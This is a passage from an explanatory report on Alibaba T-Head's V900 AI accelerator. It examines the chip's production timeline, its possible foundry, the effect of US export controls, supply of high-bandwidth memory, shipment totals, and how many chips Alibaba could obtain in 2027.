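Earlier, on 20 August, Eddie Wu said he expected T-Head's "second-generation" chip to tape out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). Tape-out is when a designer sends the finished design to the factory. Wu didn't name the chip, but it was probably the V900, because Alibaba Cloud was already renting out the M890.

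The timing is tight. A wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips, typically takes about three months to make on an advanced process, and packaging and testing add more time. For chips to be on sale in early 2027, the factory would therefore have to start making them in late 2026, which fits Wu's remark. But T-Head had samples only five weeks after the August call, so either the tape-out must have happened before the call or the samples came from an earlier version of the design. If the tests reveal a fault that requires a change to the silicon, another three months in the factory could push production past the first quarter.

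The first-quarter target is also only for the start of mass production, so a factory could meet it by starting in March, even if it had delivered very few chips by the end of the quarter. As of 26 November, DoNews still reported the first-quarter date, in an article about a visit to T-Head by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

Reports conflict on the J900's date. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) puts mass production of both the V900 and the J900 in 2027. The text of the call and TMTPost's summary both put the J900 in 2028, so Global Times probably conflated the two dates. Alibaba intends to refresh its chips every year, according to a Bloomberg report that ChinaTechNews cites. If the J900 keeps its original date, it will arrive about a year and a half after the V900 enters production.

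### Who will manufacture it?

T-Head designs chips but needs another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them. 理財周刊 found that Alibaba had never disclosed the V900's foundry, manufacturing process or packaging supplier. The magazine warned its readers, mostly Taiwanese investors, not to assume the chip would bring orders to Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry.

The manufacturer may be Chinese. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that an unnamed Chinese company was making Alibaba's newest AI chip, while TSMC had made an earlier one. In 中财网's text of the November call, Eddie Wu describes T-Head's products as 国产芯片, literally "domestically produced chips", and talks about expanding a domestic supply chain. But Chinese companies also use 国产 loosely for chips they design in China, so the term doesn't prove that the V900 is made there.

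SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the obvious candidate to make the chip. According to ChinaTechNews, Bloomberg reported at launch that it was unclear whether Alibaba works with SMIC and that SMIC was short of capacity.

### What export controls rule out

US export controls largely block Chinese chip designers from using TSMC. Since October 2022, the rules have covered advanced AI chips that foreign factories make for Chinese customers with American tools or software, which every leading foundry uses. In January 2025, the US government told foundries to presume that any processor made on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip. A foundry could overcome this presumption if an approved company packaged the chip and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has 54 billion, so a V900 several times as fast would almost certainly exceed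 the limit.

SMIC can make chips of roughly the 7-nanometre class, but export controls keep it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest processes. It therefore has to expose the same layer of a chip several times with older machines. Each additional exposure takes factory time and can introduce errors that lower the yield, the share of chips that work.

Yield, the share of chips that work, has a large effect on how many V900s can be made. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100. If the V900 is that size and half the chips work, making 500,000 takes about 17,000 wafers. If only a quarter work, it takes about 33,000. Both numbers double if each V900 contains two pieces of silicon that size, as some recent accelerators do. T-Head hasn't published the V900's size or yield, so these figures are only an illustration.

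Alibaba has also tried using AI to make chip designs smaller. 理財周刊 describes an experiment in which Qwen3.8-Max used chip-design software for more than 60 hours to reduce the area of one module, a data bus, by 42% without loss of performance. If such a module takes up 5% of a chip, the whole chip shrinks by about 2%, which wouldn't do much to relieve a shortage of wafers.

### Where could the memory come from?

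T-Head hasn't confirmed that the V900 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though both of its predecessors reportedly do. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports to China of every type of HBM then in production. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the world's supply. The rule also covered the Korean companies because they rely on American technology.

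A Chinese designer can use up old stocks of memory or turn to Chinese suppliers. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, was still working towards mass production of HBM3 at the end of 2025. HBM3 stacks usually hold 16 or 24 GB, so a V900 would need nine 24 GB stacks instead of six 36 GB ones. Nine stacks take up more room in the package and make assembly faults more likely.

A Chinese company can partly get around the restriction, as Huawei has by using HBM of its own design. But Huawei's Ascend 950DT has less memory than the company first planned, possibly because of a shortage or the cost.

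Even with a steady supply of memory, T-Head could make fewer V900s than earlier Zhenwu chips, because each V900 needs more memory. If all 560,000 Zhenwu chips that T-Head had shipped by May had 96 GB, like the 810E, they contained about 54 million GB in total, which would be enough for only about 250,000 V900s.

理財周刊 names memory, the substrates on which chips are mounted, and packaging yield as possible causes of delay. This is the magazine's own inference, and it doesn't cite anyone at T-Head's suppliers. Peddie says of the Chinese industry in general that manufacturing, memory and packaging determine how many processors a company can deploy. Parv Sharma, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the Associated Press that China's progress depends on its foundries as well as its chip designs.

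### Power and price

Without knowing the manufacturing process or chip size, outsiders can't estimate the V900's power consumption well. The cooling system in Alibaba's current rack, the AL128, can remove up to 2 kilowatts of heat per accelerator, which would be a rough upper limit on the chip's power if the new server uses the same system.

The price may remain private even after the chip goes on sale, because many customers will rent V900s from Alibaba Cloud instead of buying them. Eddie Wu said that Alibaba's profit margins in cloud and AI should improve significantly by 2028 as domestic chips replace those it used to buy from outside, Yicai Global reports. This suggests that a V900 will cost Alibaba less than the equivalent computing power from another supplier, but it doesn't indicate what Alibaba will charge customers.

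### How many Zhenwu chips are there?

On 20 May, T-Head published a shipment total for the first time. The total was 560,000 chips, for more than 400 customers in over 20 industries. China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank were among the customers. TrendForce gives the total as of the day of the announcement, while 理財周刊 gives it as of April. T-Head hasn't broken the total down by model or year, so the current rate of production can't be calculated from it.

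In November, a DoNews item about a possible stock-market listing of T-Head in Hong Kong in 2027 gave a lower figure for deliveries, more than 470,000. Cumulative deliveries can't fall, so the item probably repeated an old figure. It also gave T-Head's annual revenue as more than 10 billion yuan. Dividing that by the number of chips wouldn't give a price, because the deliveries may cover several years and T-Head also sells other products.

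Peddie writes that the 560,000 chips went to "external customers". That would be an average of about 1,400 per customer. This is a lot for a bank or a carmaker, so many of the chips are probably in Alibaba Cloud's own data centres, where outside customers rent them. It is unclear whether the total includes chips that Alibaba uses for its own services.

By September, Alibaba was counting more than 650 customers, a total that TechNode reports T-Head had passed by early August. The simplest explanation for the two figures is that the first dates from May and the second from August, although some articles present them as if they were from the same time. The definitions may also differ, since the first figure is usually described as external customers and the second as enterprise customers.

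If both counts define customers the same way, T-Head gained about 250 customers in less than three months, before Alibaba Cloud began renting out M890 supernodes on 12 August. EconoTimes still gave the figure as "more than 650" in late November, so either growth slowed or Alibaba stopped updating the number. A customer count is a poor measure of volume, since one customer may rent a single server and another thousands of chips.

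### How many V900s could Alibaba get in 2027?

Alibaba has published no production target. According to 赵, Eddie Wu said at the launch that T-Head's annual shipments would rise greatly because its products had matured and customers were using them widely. Wu gave no figure or baseline year.

In the same speech, Wu said that shortages throughout the data-centre supply chain were limiting how fast Alibaba could expand, and that demand far exceeded what the company could supply. Shipments could therefore rise greatly and still fall short of demand.

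A US rule of 16 November has made the V900 more urgent. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) says the rule requires licences for some deals in which overseas data centres provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The newsletter reports that Wu said on the November call that the rule would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027, and that the company might lower its 20-gigawatt target for data-centre capacity. Sean says Alibaba's own chips are the bottleneck until they ship in volume. Wu expects cloud revenue growth to slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45% next year, then return to over 50% in 2028.

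The 20-gigawatt target would require far more chips than T-Head has made so far. The AL128 can supply about 2.7 kilowatts per accelerator, including power for the rest of the rack. At that rate, even half of the 20 gigawatts would power about 3.7 million accelerators, more than six times T-Head's total shipments up to May. Other companies could supply some of them. Yicai Global reports that Wu expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips only after 2027, so Alibaba will probably still rely partly on other suppliers during the V900's first year.

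The promised cluster would hold 500,000 V900s, nearly as many chips as T-Head had shipped by May. Supplying them would take five years at 100,000 a year, or two years at 250,000.

Even a slow start to production could supply enough V900s for Qwen, since 10,000 of them could train a 10-trillion-parameter model within eight months in the earlier example. But a slow start would leave few chips for outside customers.
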